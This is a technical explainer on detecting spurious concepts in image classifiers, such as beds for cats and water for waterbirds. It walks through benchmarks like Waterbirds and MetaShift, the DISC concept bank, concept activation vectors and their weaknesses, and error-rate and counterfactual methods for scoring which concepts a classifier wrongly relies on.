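# Finding a spurious concept in a concept bank and retraining an image classifier to stop using it

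## The problem and the repair in outline

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes such as "cat" and "dog". It learns from labelled examples, but each label applies to the whole picture and doesn't indicate which part of it matters. If most of the training cats lie on beds and hardly any of the dogs do, the bed predicts the label almost as well as the cat does, and the network may learn to rely on the bed. It will then classify a dog on a bed as a cat, and may miss a cat on a desk.

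The link between beds and cats is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) defines a spurious attribute as one that has no causal relation to the true label and correlates with it only because of how the data was sampled. Its method, DISC, belongs to a family of methods that search a library of named visual concepts ("bed", "stripes", "forest") for those a classifier wrongly relies on. They then retrain the classifier on data in which those concepts no longer predict the class.

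Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It adjusts the network's parameters to make the average loss over the n training images as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the network's output for image i, yᵢ is the correct label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output gets further from the label. Every image has equal weight, so using a feature that gives the right answer on 95 images in 100 greatly reduces the average penalty, even if the feature has nothing to do with cats. The five exceptions do little to offset this. Wu and colleagues point out that if every cat in the training set appeared with a bed, nothing in the data would distinguish the two, so their method assumes that some cats appear without one.

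*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) reports an experiment that nearly isolates the effect. Each cat-or-dog classifier was trained on 400 images, with the cats always taken from pictures with sofas or beds, and tested on the same 129 pictures of dogs with shelves. Only the objects pictured with the training dogs varied. When those objects were cabinets or beds, the ERM classifier got 84.4% of the test dogs right. Its accuracy was 60.5% with bags or boxes, 35.7% with benches or bikes, and 24.0% with boats or surfboards. The last two results are well below the 50% expected from random guessing, and those classifiers had probably learned something like "indoors means cat". But because the test set held only dogs, the results cannot distinguish a reliance on furniture from a general lean towards "cat" in unfamiliar pictures.

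### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy tends to hide this failure, because test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same small share of exceptions. Researchers expose it by splitting the test images into groups. A group is the set of images that share a class and a value of the spurious attribute, so two classes and two values make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst:

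worst-group accuracy of f = min over groups g of Acc_g(f)

The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of land (bamboo or broadleaf forest) or water (ocean or lake). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class got the matching background. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The last column below shows the results for an imaginary classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water.

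| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of the background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

On data with the training proportions this classifier is right for 4,555 images out of 4,795, or 95.0%. Its worst-group accuracy is zero.

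Real networks come close to it. After a single pass through the training data, an ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained reached an average test accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. A network that they trained to convergence reached 97.3% and 60.0%, so worst-group accuracy was more than 50 points higher while the average was only 3.5 points higher. The converged network labelled the training images correctly in all four groups, so it had presumably memorised many of the 56 waterbirds on land without learning what they share with other waterbirds.

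The test set holds equal numbers of each bird on land and on water, so a plain average would give the background-only classifier 50% and expose its failure. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set, to approximate the average on a test set with the same skew. Waterbirds on land then make up 1.2% of the total, so getting four in ten of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a point.

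Measuring worst-group accuracy requires knowing the spurious attribute in advance and having test images labelled with it, so the measure cannot detect a shortcut that nobody thought to label.

### The other test sets

Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Gender is the spurious attribute, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM), the network had an average accuracy of 94.8%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%.

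MetaShift is a collection of image sets from which researchers can build tests. Liang and Zou made it by sorting photographs from Visual Genome, a large collection with labels for every object in the picture, into 12,868 sets across 410 classes according to what else each picture contains. For DISC, Wu and colleagues trained on 231 cats with sofas, 380 cats with beds, 145 dogs with benches and 367 dogs with bikes. They tested on 201 cats and 259 dogs with shelves. Shelves define neither class's training set, so there are only two test groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lower of the accuracy on cats and the accuracy on dogs. The groups are so small that one cat changes the accuracy on cats by half a percentage point, and at around 70% accuracy the standard error is roughly three points. The validation set, normally used to choose a model's settings, consists of another 34 cats and 47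 dogs with shelves, so anyone who tunes on it has already looked at the test context. The split is still in use, for instance in *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026).

A second cat-and-dog task, in which the spurious attribute is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors, is also called MetaShift. Its results are not comparable with those from the shelf test, because it tests combinations that are rare in training rather than a setting that is new to both classes. Liang and Zou's version has 1,700 training images from Visual Genome, of which the exceptions (outdoor cats and indoor dogs) make up 12%, 6% or 1%, and 576 test images in even proportions. They also applied their construction to COCO, another large annotated photo collection, so readers can't tell from the name alone which photographs a result is based on. Scores on the indoor/outdoor task also depend heavily on the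 share of exceptions in training. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 71.5% to 56.2% as that share went from 12% to 1%.

In the ISIC test, the classifier sorts close-up photographs of skin lesions into benign lesions and melanomas. Seven artefacts in the photographs can mislead it: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches. Each split has 1,826 training images, in which certain links between artefact and diagnosis are strengthened, and 618 test images, in which those links are reversed. The seven artefacts can combine in 128 ways, far too many for 618 images to cover, so Wu and colleagues report no worst-group result for this test. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random melanoma above a random benign lesion. Guessing gives 50%, and a classifier that relies on the artefacts can do worse because the links are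 reversed.

In FMoW, the classifier must identify the use of a building or piece of land in a satellite image, choosing from 62 categories such as park, dam or airport. The groups are world regions, with 34,816 training images from Europe and only 1,582 from Africa. The dataset comes with no named spurious attribute, so a better worst-region score is welcome but cannot confirm that a method found the right concept.

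### The usual remedies

Four earlier remedies serve as the standard comparisons, and they differ in how much labelling they demand.

Upweighting makes images from rare groups count for more in the loss, typically in inverse proportion to the size of the group. On Waterbirds, an image of a waterbird on land would count about 62 times as much as one of a landbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues' method, GroupDRO, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. They found that it needs strong regularization, which keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Without strong regularization, the network memorizes the training images in every group, so no group has a high loss left to reduce, and GroupDRO scored the same 41.1% as ERM on CelebA. Both methods need a group label on every training image.

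Just Train Twice (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) needs far fewer group labels. It trains a first network briefly with ERM, collects the training images it misclassifies, and trains a second network in which those images count several times. The hope is that the misclassified images are mostly exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. Training uses no group labels, but choosing the settings requires a small validation set that has them, and Liu and colleagues found this set essential.

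*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces LISA, which blends pairs of training images in a random proportion. Each pair is either two images of the same class with different values of the spurious attribute (a waterbird on land and a waterbird on water) or two images of different classes with the same value, in which case LISA blends the labels too. Choosing these pairs requires attribute labels. On FMoW and two other datasets, Yao and colleagues ignored those labels and blended images within each class, which worked best there.

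DISC mostly does not use group labels in training. Waterbirds is an exception because its imbalance is so extreme that Wu and colleagues upweighted the minority group to get more stable results, which requires knowing which images belong to that group.

### The repair in four steps

The methods that work through named concepts share an outline, though they fill it in differently.

1. Build a concept bank, a library in which example images, a text phrase or a direction in the network's internal space (a concept activation vector) stands for each concept.
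2. Score every concept for how far the classifier wrongly relies on it, and for which class. In the running example "bed" should come out near the top for "cat".
3. Rebalance the training data so that the high-scoring concepts stop predicting the class. DISC does this by blending pictures of beds into the pictures of dogs; other methods count how often each concept occurs with each class and even out the counts.
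4. Retrain the classifier on the changed data.

DISC repeats the second, third and fourth steps, computing new scores on every pass through the data, because a network may pick up different shortcuts at different stages of training.

The third step follows from a diagnosis by Wu and colleagues, who attribute the problem to the uneven distribution of the concept across classes. Once beds are as common among the dogs as among the cats, a bed carries no information about the label, and using it no longer helps ERM reduce the training error. Liang and Zou's shelf experiment fits this account, since their classifier did best when some of the training dogs, too, came from pictures with beds. The retraining also doesn't have to start from scratch. Yazdan Parast and colleagues note that an ERM network's internal features often encode both the bird and the background, and that much of the fault may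 lie in the final layer, which turns the features into a decision.

GroupDRO and upweighting require an attribute that a person has already identified. Just Train Twice doesn't require one, but it doesn't identify one either. It produces a set of misclassified images, and someone would have to look through them to guess what they have in common. Heat maps mark the region behind a prediction, but not which concept in that region mattered. Wu and colleagues show one for a dog that the classifier took for a cat, and it doesn't show whether the error came from the whiteness, the wrinkled texture or the pillow.

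A ranked list of words is easier for a person to check and dispute. If "bed" and "curtain" head the list for "cat", a person can compare them with the training pictures. The DISC library also contains "paw" and "muzzle", and if one of those ranked first, anyone could see that it was part of the animal and remove it before the third step pasted paws into pictures of the other class. The design allows this check, but Wu and colleagues did not test it. In their experiments, people chose the broad categories of concept for each dataset (only colours and textures for the skin lesions, for example), and a filtering module narrowed these down to concepts relevant to the dataset. The scores then determined how often images of each remaining concept went into the training data.

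## Building the concept bank

DISC can only find concepts that are in its concept bank. The source of the bank's images also matters because DISC uses them twice, first to find the direction in the classifier's internal space that corresponds to each concept, and later to blend into the training images.

### Where the concepts come from

One option is to use photographs in which people have already marked what is visible, usually those in BRODEN. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes BRODEN as four combined datasets with labels for more than 1,190 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, colours, scenes and textures. There can be few images per concept. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) gives an average of 50.

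Wu and colleagues noticed that BRODEN's pictures of trees very often included people, such as hikers, so a "tree" direction learned from them could partly be a "person" direction. The tree pictures that they generated with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, included people much less often. The researchers give no counts for either set, and they concede that a generative model also has biases. They expect these to be milder for simple concepts because the model learned from far more images. That is plausible for trees and hikers, but adding images doesn't remove a correlation that holds in most of them. If most photographs of beds show bedrooms, a model that learned from them will probably generate beds in bedrooms too.

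Generated images are at least easy to make. With the code Wu and colleagues released, a user can add a word to a file and have Stable Diffusion produce 200 pictures of it.

Another approach needs no example images. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions, places pictures and phrases in a shared space, so the similarity between a photograph and the word "bed" can score how strongly the photograph shows a bed. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) score concepts this way in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, using CLIP for everyday photographs and a biomedical counterpart, BioMedCLIP, for skin lesions. They study concept bottleneck models, which compute a score for each concept and then classify the image from those scores alone.

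Adding a new concept now takes only a typed phrase. CLIP represents that phrase in its own embedding space, but the classifier that needs repair may be a different network. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites earlier work in which a linear map was often enough to carry concept directions from one model to another. A phrase also provides no pixels to blend into a training image, so Enouen and Galhotra returned to DISC's generated images for that step.

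Phrases can also be less precise than they look. In one of Enouen and Galhotra's cat-or-dog classifiers, the five leading concepts for "cat" included both "long whiskers" and "short whiskers", while those for "dog" included long and short snouts and wide and narrow muzzles. In their hair-colour classifier, "less visible roots" and "more visible roots" both counted towards blond. The scores seem to depend mostly on the noun and little on the adjective. This hardly matters for a concept like "bed", but it would matter for a shortcut that depends on an adjective.

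The phrases can come from a language model. Enouen and Galhotra prompted GPT-4o for the important visual features of each class, got answers such as "slit pupils" and "floppy ears", and pruned the list by hand. For a cat, this prompt will produce parts of the cat, so it is a poor way to find spurious concepts such as beds. Enouen and Galhotra used it because they wanted concepts that a classifier should use. They point out that Choi and colleagues had earlier built concept bottleneck models from DISC's bank, and that none of its concepts separated waterbirds from landbirds well. Removing every spurious concept from such a model leaves nothing useful. Enouen and Galhotra therefore kept DISC's concepts and added legitimate ones. For Waterbirds these came from an existing set of bird attributes (such as "hooked seabird beak"), and for skin lesions they were eight diagnostic signs.

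### What the DISC bank contains

Wu and colleagues built a bank of 224 concepts in six categories, with 200 images for each concept. They generated every image with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using only the concept's name or its plural as the prompt.

| Category | Examples | Test sets that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | blackness, greenness, redness | MetaShift, Waterbirds, FMoW, ISIC |
| Texture | stripes, dotted, stained, wrinkled | MetaShift, Waterbirds, FMoW, ISIC |
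| Nature | bamboo, forest, sand, water | MetaShift, Waterbirds, FMoW |
| City | bench, building, fence, streets | MetaShift, FMoW |
| Household | bed, bedrooms, curtain, sofa | MetaShift |
| Others | bicycle, cat, dog, hair, paw | MetaShift |

The sorting is rough. "Muzzle" is under Nature, and "ground" appears in three categories. A one-word prompt also doesn't specify which meaning of words like "palm", "mouse" or "coach" the image generator should depict. Several concepts overlap heavily, such as "bed", "bedrooms", "bedclothes" and "headboard".

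The bank includes "cat" and "dog". Enouen and Galhotra deleted both words from their copy before using it on cats and dogs. DISC relies only on its filtering module and its scores to avoid blending pictures of cats into the dog class.

A computer can handle a bank of 224 concepts more easily than a person can. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well 125 people could use concept-based explanations. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 to consider, and 56.8% when they had 32. Most wanted no more than 32. Users are unlikely to read all 224 scores carefully, so in practice they see the top few and trust the ranking for the rest.

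### From example images to a vector

DISC treats the classifier as an encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers, followed by a final linear layer, which turns that list into a score for each class. In ResNet-50, the network used for every test set except FMoW, the list has 2,048 numbers, so each image is a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. A concept activation vector (CAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a direction in this space. Wu and colleagues compute one as follows.

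1. Take 150 images of the concept as positive examples, and draw 150 images at random from the other concepts in the bank as negative examples.
2. Run all 300 through the encoder, which gives 300 points.
3. Fit a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that separates the positive points from the negative ones with the widest margin.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to that boundary, on the side of the positive examples.

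If z is the point for an image, the boundary consists of all points where

v · z + b = 0

and v is the CAV. For "bed", moving a point in the direction of v makes the image more bed-like by the standard of these 300 examples. DISC can then ask whether a step in this direction favours "cat", and it derives its concept sensitivity from how much the answer varies between subsets of the training data. The encoder changes during training, so the points move and DISC has to fit the vectors again. Wu and colleagues list this extra computation as a limitation.

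*FastCAV* (2025), which presents a faster way to compute these vectors, recommends at least 60 images per concept, so 150 examples are plenty by that standard. The recommendation is based on how accurately the vectors separate concept images from random ones. But separating the training images is weak evidence that a vector represents its concept, because in a space with 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always divide 300 points perfectly, however they are labeled. Even 150 arbitrary pictures labeled "bed" would produce a vector. Accuracy on new images is a better test, but it doesn't show which feature of the images the boundary depends on.

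### What else a vector can pick up

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues designed an experiment to show how misleading that accuracy can be, using a standard ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from BRODEN. For each object, they trained an ordinary linear classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 images that the classifier had wrongly identified as containing the object and used them as the positive examples for a second classifier, so the second "horse" classifier, for example, had no horses in its training set.

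The second set of classifiers did nearly as well as the ordinary ones. Averaged over the 148 objects, they got 74% of test images right, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for each object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

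Some of this overlap follows from the design, because the first classifier selected the examples for the second. Some of the wrongly accepted images may also have contained look-alikes, such as cows instead of horses, and not just similar scenery. But scenery clearly plays a part. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated images to match the "car" vector, the images included stretches of road and vegetation. The "building" vector gave a lot of weight to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor photograph.

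The vectors are still somewhat informative. In the same network, a step along the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, against roughly 50% for most other classes. A CAV seems to represent a mixture of the concept and the things that often appear with it. In the running example, a classifier that relies on indoor scenes in general could therefore get a high score for "bed".

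Better training data for the vector can reduce the mixing. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used BRODEN's outlines of each object to train vectors to match the outlined region, and the resulting images showed boats with less water and cars with fewer roads. Stable Diffusion does not outline the objects in its images, so a generated bank cannot use this method unless someone adds the outlines. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that vectors generally align better with their concepts if they ignore where in the image a feature occurs. DISC already benefits from this because ResNet-50 averages its features over the whole image before the final layer.

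The choice of negative examples affects the result in two ways. One is chance, since a different random draw gives a different boundary. Wenkmann and Garreau analysed this case by holding the positive examples fixed and drawing N negative ones at random. Under mild assumptions they proved that the vector settles towards a limit as N grows, with a total variance of roughly

Var(v) ≈ C / N

where the constant C depends on the network, the layer and the way of fitting the vector. Doubling the number of negative examples halves the variance. Their experiments on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text, with N between 10 and 300, followed the same pattern.

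For correcting bias, where the direction has to be stable, they advise using as many negative examples as resources allow. They also recommend replacing the support vector machine with a simpler calculation, the average of the positive points minus the average of the negative ones. In their test on tabular data, this gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing. DISC uses 150 negative examples, although the full bank could supply 44,600 for each concept. Using more would take longer, and DISC would spend that extra time repeatedly during training.

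The other effect doesn't shrink as N grows, because the limit itself depends on what kind of images serve as negatives. If the negatives for "bed" are random pictures of lakes, stripes and buses, anything typical of bedrooms, including curtains and lamplight, can distinguish the pictures of beds from them. Only the bed itself would distinguish those pictures from bedrooms with no bed in view. Wu and colleagues used random negatives for simplicity, but they suggest using related ones in future work, such as grass and flowers for "tree".

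The choice of positive examples matters at least as much. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed vectors for 32 concepts in a scene-recognition network twice, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal, both part of BRODEN. The vectors worked well on their own data, with an average AUROC of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, and for "rock" it was slightly below zero. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would also have a similarity near zero. So at least two nearly unrelated directions passed the usual test for a "rock" vector.

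Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the example images should resemble the network's training data. Generated images can show a concept without the objects that often appear with it, such as a tree without hikers, but they may look unlike that data. Nothing in a skin-lesion classifier's training set looks like a Stable Diffusion image of "stripes", and the encoder's output for such an image may have little in common with its output for a ruler lying on skin.

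They also question whether networks use these concepts at all. Concepts were often harder to detect from a network's features than the classes they were supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder to learn than "bathroom". A network is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by its bathtub if it detects the bathtub less reliably than the room. The same applies to shortcuts, since a classifier can only rely on beds to the extent that its features register them. A vector might identify beds perfectly in generated images and still miss a half-hidden one in a real photograph. MetaShift's photographs have object labels, so Wu and colleagues could have tested the "bed" vector on real beds, but they don't report doing so.

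### Choosing the categories

Wu and colleagues choose the categories separately for each dataset to avoid absurd blends, such as an animal mixed into a satellite image, and to save computation. They argue that anyone working with a dataset knows roughly what it depicts, and that choosing among six categories takes little effort.

Choosing which categories of concept to include takes little effort, but it builds a good deal of information into the bank. The bank for Waterbirds included only colours, textures and nature. This excluded "bird", "beak" and nearly everything else that belongs to an animal, and left bamboo, forest, lake and sea, which closely match the dataset's backgrounds. DISC still had to rank the concepts and assign each to a class, but the top-ranked concept could only be a colour, a texture or a piece of landscape, not a part of the bird.

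The selection put the method at a disadvantage on the skin lesions because Wu and colleagues left out the category Others, which contains hair. Hair is one of the seven known artefacts in ISIC and the only one named in the bank.

Enouen and Galhotra object to selection of this kind because it requires knowledge of the classification task. They are criticising Choi and colleagues' reuse of the bank, but the objection applies equally to the original. They kept all the categories for their other test sets but used only the textures for ISIC. Since they object to selection, this exception suggests that most of the bank makes little sense for medical images. Wu and colleagues propose that an image recognition model could one day do the selecting, by listing the objects in a dataset and pulling the matching concepts from the bank. This would suit everyday objects such as cats and sofas, but selecting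 a concept for gel bubbles on skin would require a model that can already recognise them.

### When the true concept is missing

In the ISIC test, DISC's concept bank had no concepts for the real artefacts. Wu and colleagues added up each concept's sensitivity over training, and "dotted" (0.056), "stripes" (0.032) and "stained" (0.030) had the three highest totals. They then measured how strongly each real artefact was associated with the diagnosis, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Rulers scored 0.411, ink markings 0.215 and gel bubbles 0.184, all among the strongest associations. Wu and colleagues match the two lists by appearance, since ruler marks look like stripes, gel bubbles like dots, and ink like a stain.

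The concepts do resemble the artefacts, but the comparison was made afterwards, by eye, with fewer than 60 colours and textures to choose from. The order also differs: rulers had by far the strongest link with the diagnosis, but "dotted", which corresponds to the weakest of the three artefacts, ranked first by a wide margin. The two measures capture different things, so they don't contradict each other, but a user can't tell from the ranking which artefact to remove first.

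Two of the three words, "dotted" and "stripes", could also describe features of the lesion itself, which the classifier ought to use. The diagnostic signs that Enouen and Galhotra used for skin lesions include "irregular dots and globules" and "irregular streaks". A dermatologist who saw both words at the top of the list could reasonably take them for these signs, so the words alone don't show whether DISC found an artefact or a symptom.

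Wu and colleagues also deliberately removed concepts from the bank. For MetaShift, they removed "sofa" and "bed", the two objects that appear with cats in the training images. For Waterbirds, they removed "bamboo" and "forest", which appear with landbirds.

| Test set | Top three before | Top three after | Change in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift (cat) | wrinkle, bed, curtain | fireplace, bedrooms, paisley | −0.2 points |
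| Waterbirds (landbird) | bamboo, forests, flowerpot | canopy, ground, plant | −0.9 points |

Wu and colleagues interpret this as robustness. A forest and a canopy share leaves and greenness, so their vectors are similar, and "canopy" can replace "forest" when "forest" is removed. The losses are small. On MetaShift, the spread between DISC's runs was 1.4 points, so a change of 0.2 is indistinguishable from no change. On Waterbirds, the spread was 0.4, so the drop of 0.9 is more likely to be real.

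The test was easy, though. "Bedrooms" stayed in the bank when "bed" was removed, and a generated picture of a bedroom will nearly always contain a bed. "Bedclothes", "headboard" and "armchair" stayed as well. A harder test would have removed all the furniture. Wu and colleagues suspect that DISC performs worse than GroupDRO on Waterbirds because the images in the bank don't exactly cover the spurious attributes. If so, stand-ins hurt performance even when the bank is complete.

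"Wrinkle" and "curtain" also dropped out of the top three on MetaShift, and "flowerpot" did on Waterbirds, although nobody had removed them. Removing two of more than 200 concepts should barely affect the vectors for the others. The most likely explanation is that the ranking below the very top changes from one training run to the next. If so, a user who ran DISC twice on the same data might get two different accounts of what was wrong with the data.

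A stand-in concept can be good enough for the repair. If DISC blends fireplaces and bedrooms into the dog pictures, dogs start to appear in domestic interiors, and being indoors becomes a weaker clue to "cat". But a stand-in can mislead someone trying to identify the cause. Before the removal, the list for "cat" correctly included "bed". Afterwards, "fireplace" came first, and someone who took that literally would search the cat pictures for fireplaces, although the photographs had been chosen for their sofas and beds. The output doesn't show whether the right concept was available, because some concept always ranks first.

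DISC therefore reports the nearest concept in its bank, measured using vectors that mix each concept with its surroundings. "Fireplace" is still a useful hint, since it points a person towards living rooms and away from fur or ears. To find the cause, that person has to look at the training pictures and work out what they have in common. Some later methods avoid the problem of missing words by not using a fixed list, but the words they produce can still be vague.

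## Scoring concepts on the images the model gets wrong

The next step is to score each concept in the bank by how much the classifier wrongly relies on it. The classifier's mistakes are the most direct evidence. If it misclassifies dogs far more often when they lie on beds, the bed is a likely cause.

### The difference in error rates

For a concept c and a class y, the simplest score is

score(c, y) = error rate on images of y with c − error rate on images of y without c

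*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) makes the same comparison for chest X-rays. It calls an attribute an "error attribute" if the classifier does much worse on images of a class with the attribute than on images of the same class without it.

In an invented example, a cat-or-dog classifier gets 40 of 200 held-out dog pictures wrong, and someone has noted which pictures show a bed and which show a visibly furry animal.

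| Concept | Wrong, with the concept | Wrong, without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 24 of 40 (60%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | 50 points |
| furry | 38 of 180 (21%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 11 points |

Fur appears in 38 of the 40 mistakes and beds in only 24, but counting concepts in the mistakes alone is misleading because nearly all the dogs are furry, including the ones the classifier gets right. The comparison accounts for this and leaves an 11-point difference for fur. That difference depends heavily on the 20 dogs without visible fur and has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be chance. The 50-point difference for "bed" is about six times its standard error.

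With only two classes, the classifier calls every misclassified dog a cat. If beds make those errors more common, beds push the prediction towards "cat". The classifier probably learned this from the cat pictures, where beds were common. The dog pictures therefore need more beds, since adding beds to the cat pictures would strengthen the link. DISC follows this rule when it adds images of a concept to every class except the dominant one. With more than two classes, the error rate for "dog" doesn't show which class the bed is tied to, so someone has to check what the classifier called the misclassified dogs.

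Another possible explanation is that bedclothes hide part of the animal and make the image harder to classify. The cat images can help to tell which explanation is right. A classifier that associates beds with "cat" should do better on cats with beds than on cats without them, whereas bedclothes that hide the animal should raise the error rate in both classes.

A shortcut can therefore have opposite effects on two classes. For example, water in the background raises accuracy on waterbirds and lowers it on landbirds. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2023) looks for concepts whose presence lowers accuracy. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed et al., 2024) looks for concepts whose absence raises the error rate of a class by at least 10% over the rate for the whole class. In its medical example, many patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) already have a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to look for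 the tube and miss patients without one.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, capture both directions in one number:

γ(c, y) = tanh |log(accuracy on y with c / accuracy on y without c)|

The score runs from 0 to 1. In the invented example, it is 0.67 for "bed" (accuracies of 40% and 90%) and 0.13 for "furry". Because of the absolute value, 0.67 could also mean that beds help the classifier recognise dogs, so anyone deciding which class to change has to check the two accuracies.

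Sometimes a single concept explains little of a drop in accuracy. Rezaei and colleagues found that a classifier recognised apes 86.23% of the time overall, but only 41.88% of the time when the ape was black, hanging and on a branch. Each of those tags alone lowered accuracy by less. Their method, PRIME, reports a combination only if removing any one tag gives a set of images on which the classifier is more accurate. With about 100 tags per class and up to four tags at a time, there are roughly four million combinations, and some will have low accuracy by chance. They therefore set a minimum number of images for each combination (30 in one search) and confirmed that accuracy also fell on unseen images with the same tags.

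These scores require a yes-or-no label for whether each image shows the concept. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) avoids these labels with its Bias-to-Text method. The method takes a word's average CLIP similarity to the misclassified images of a class and subtracts its average similarity to the correctly classified ones. "Bamboo" scored 2.85 for waterbirds, while "bird" scored close to zero because it fits both sets equally well.

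### Conceptual counterfactual explanations

Comparing error rates takes many images. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) presents a method, CCE, that can work from a single mistake. CCE searches for a small set of changes, such as "less bed" or "more snow", that would have led the classifier to the correct answer.

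CCE doesn't edit the picture. Like DISC, it splits the network into an encoder b and an upper part t, which turns an image's point b(x) into class probabilities. It then moves the point along the concept activation vectors. For an image with the correct label y, it looks for the weights w that minimize

L(y, t(b(x) + Σ wᵢc̃ᵢ)) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂

subject to wᵢ^min ≤ wᵢ ≤ wᵢ^max for every concept i

The first term, L, is the usual classification loss. The second is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to leave most weights at zero, so the explanation includes only a few concepts. The third penalizes large weights. Abid and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.01. They scaled every concept vector so that a weight of 1 adds the largest amount of the concept found in the images used to learn it. Without this scaling, the weights for "redness" and "bed" would not be comparable.

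The limits on w keep the changes realistic. Let dᵢ(x) be the distance of the image from the boundary for concept i, positive on the side where the concept is present. If dᵢ(x) is above zero, the picture already shows the concept, and the upper limit is zero, so CCE can only reduce it. Otherwise the upper limit is

wᵢ^max = (dᵢ^max − dᵢ(x)) / dᵢ^max

where dᵢ^max is the distance of the strongest example. Suppose that the strongest bed picture lies 4 units inside the boundary and the misclassified picture lies 1 unit outside it. The limit is then (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25, just enough to make the picture as bed-like as the strongest example. Lower limits work in the same way and prevent CCE from removing a concept that isn't there.

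CCE finds the weights by taking a small step that reduces the total, moving any weight that has crossed a limit back to that limit, and repeating until the weights settle. This takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on one processor. The penalties and limits can stop the search before the predicted label changes, so the weights may make the right answer more likely without correcting the mistake.

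The sign of a concept's weight indicates which class the concept favours. For a dog on a bed that the classifier calls a cat, "bed" should get a large negative weight, since removing that concept helps correct the prediction. For a cat on a desk that the classifier calls a dog, "bed" should get a large positive weight. Both results suggest that the classifier links beds with cats.

To score a whole class, Abid and colleagues find one shared set of weights for N mistakes. They average the loss over those mistakes and keep the penalties as they were:

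(1/N) Σₙ L(yₙ, t(b(xₙ) + Σ wᵢc̃ᵢ)) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂

They also average the limits, which weakens the safeguard because a concept present in some pictures and absent from others can now increase in all of them. The mistakes should also come from one class at a time. If cats and dogs are mixed, the bed concept has to increase to correct the cats on desks and decrease to correct the dogs on beds, and the two changes can cancel out.

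### Tests with planted correlations

Abid and colleagues tested CCE on 20 classifiers with known spurious concepts, each trained to tell cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants apart. In each training set of 750 images, one class appeared only with a particular object or setting, such as dogs only in snow. They retrained only the final layer of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The concept bank held 168 concepts, mostly adapted from BRODEN.

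The evaluation of CCE used 50 misclassified images for each classifier. The images showed the affected class without the planted concept, such as dogs with no snow, and the measure was how often CCE ranked that concept among its top three. CCE was also run on a control classifier trained without a planted link, and compared with a simpler version that adds one concept at a time and measures how much the probability of the correct class rises.

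| Method | Planted concept in the top three | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |
| CoCoX (an earlier counterfactual method) | 73% | 4.63 |
| CCE, one concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CCE, full version | 95% | 1.85 |
| CCE on the control classifier | 4% | 32.3 |

This result may understate how well CoCoX works. The public CoCoX code did not include the algorithm, so Abid and colleagues had to rebuild it from the description and choose the settings themselves.

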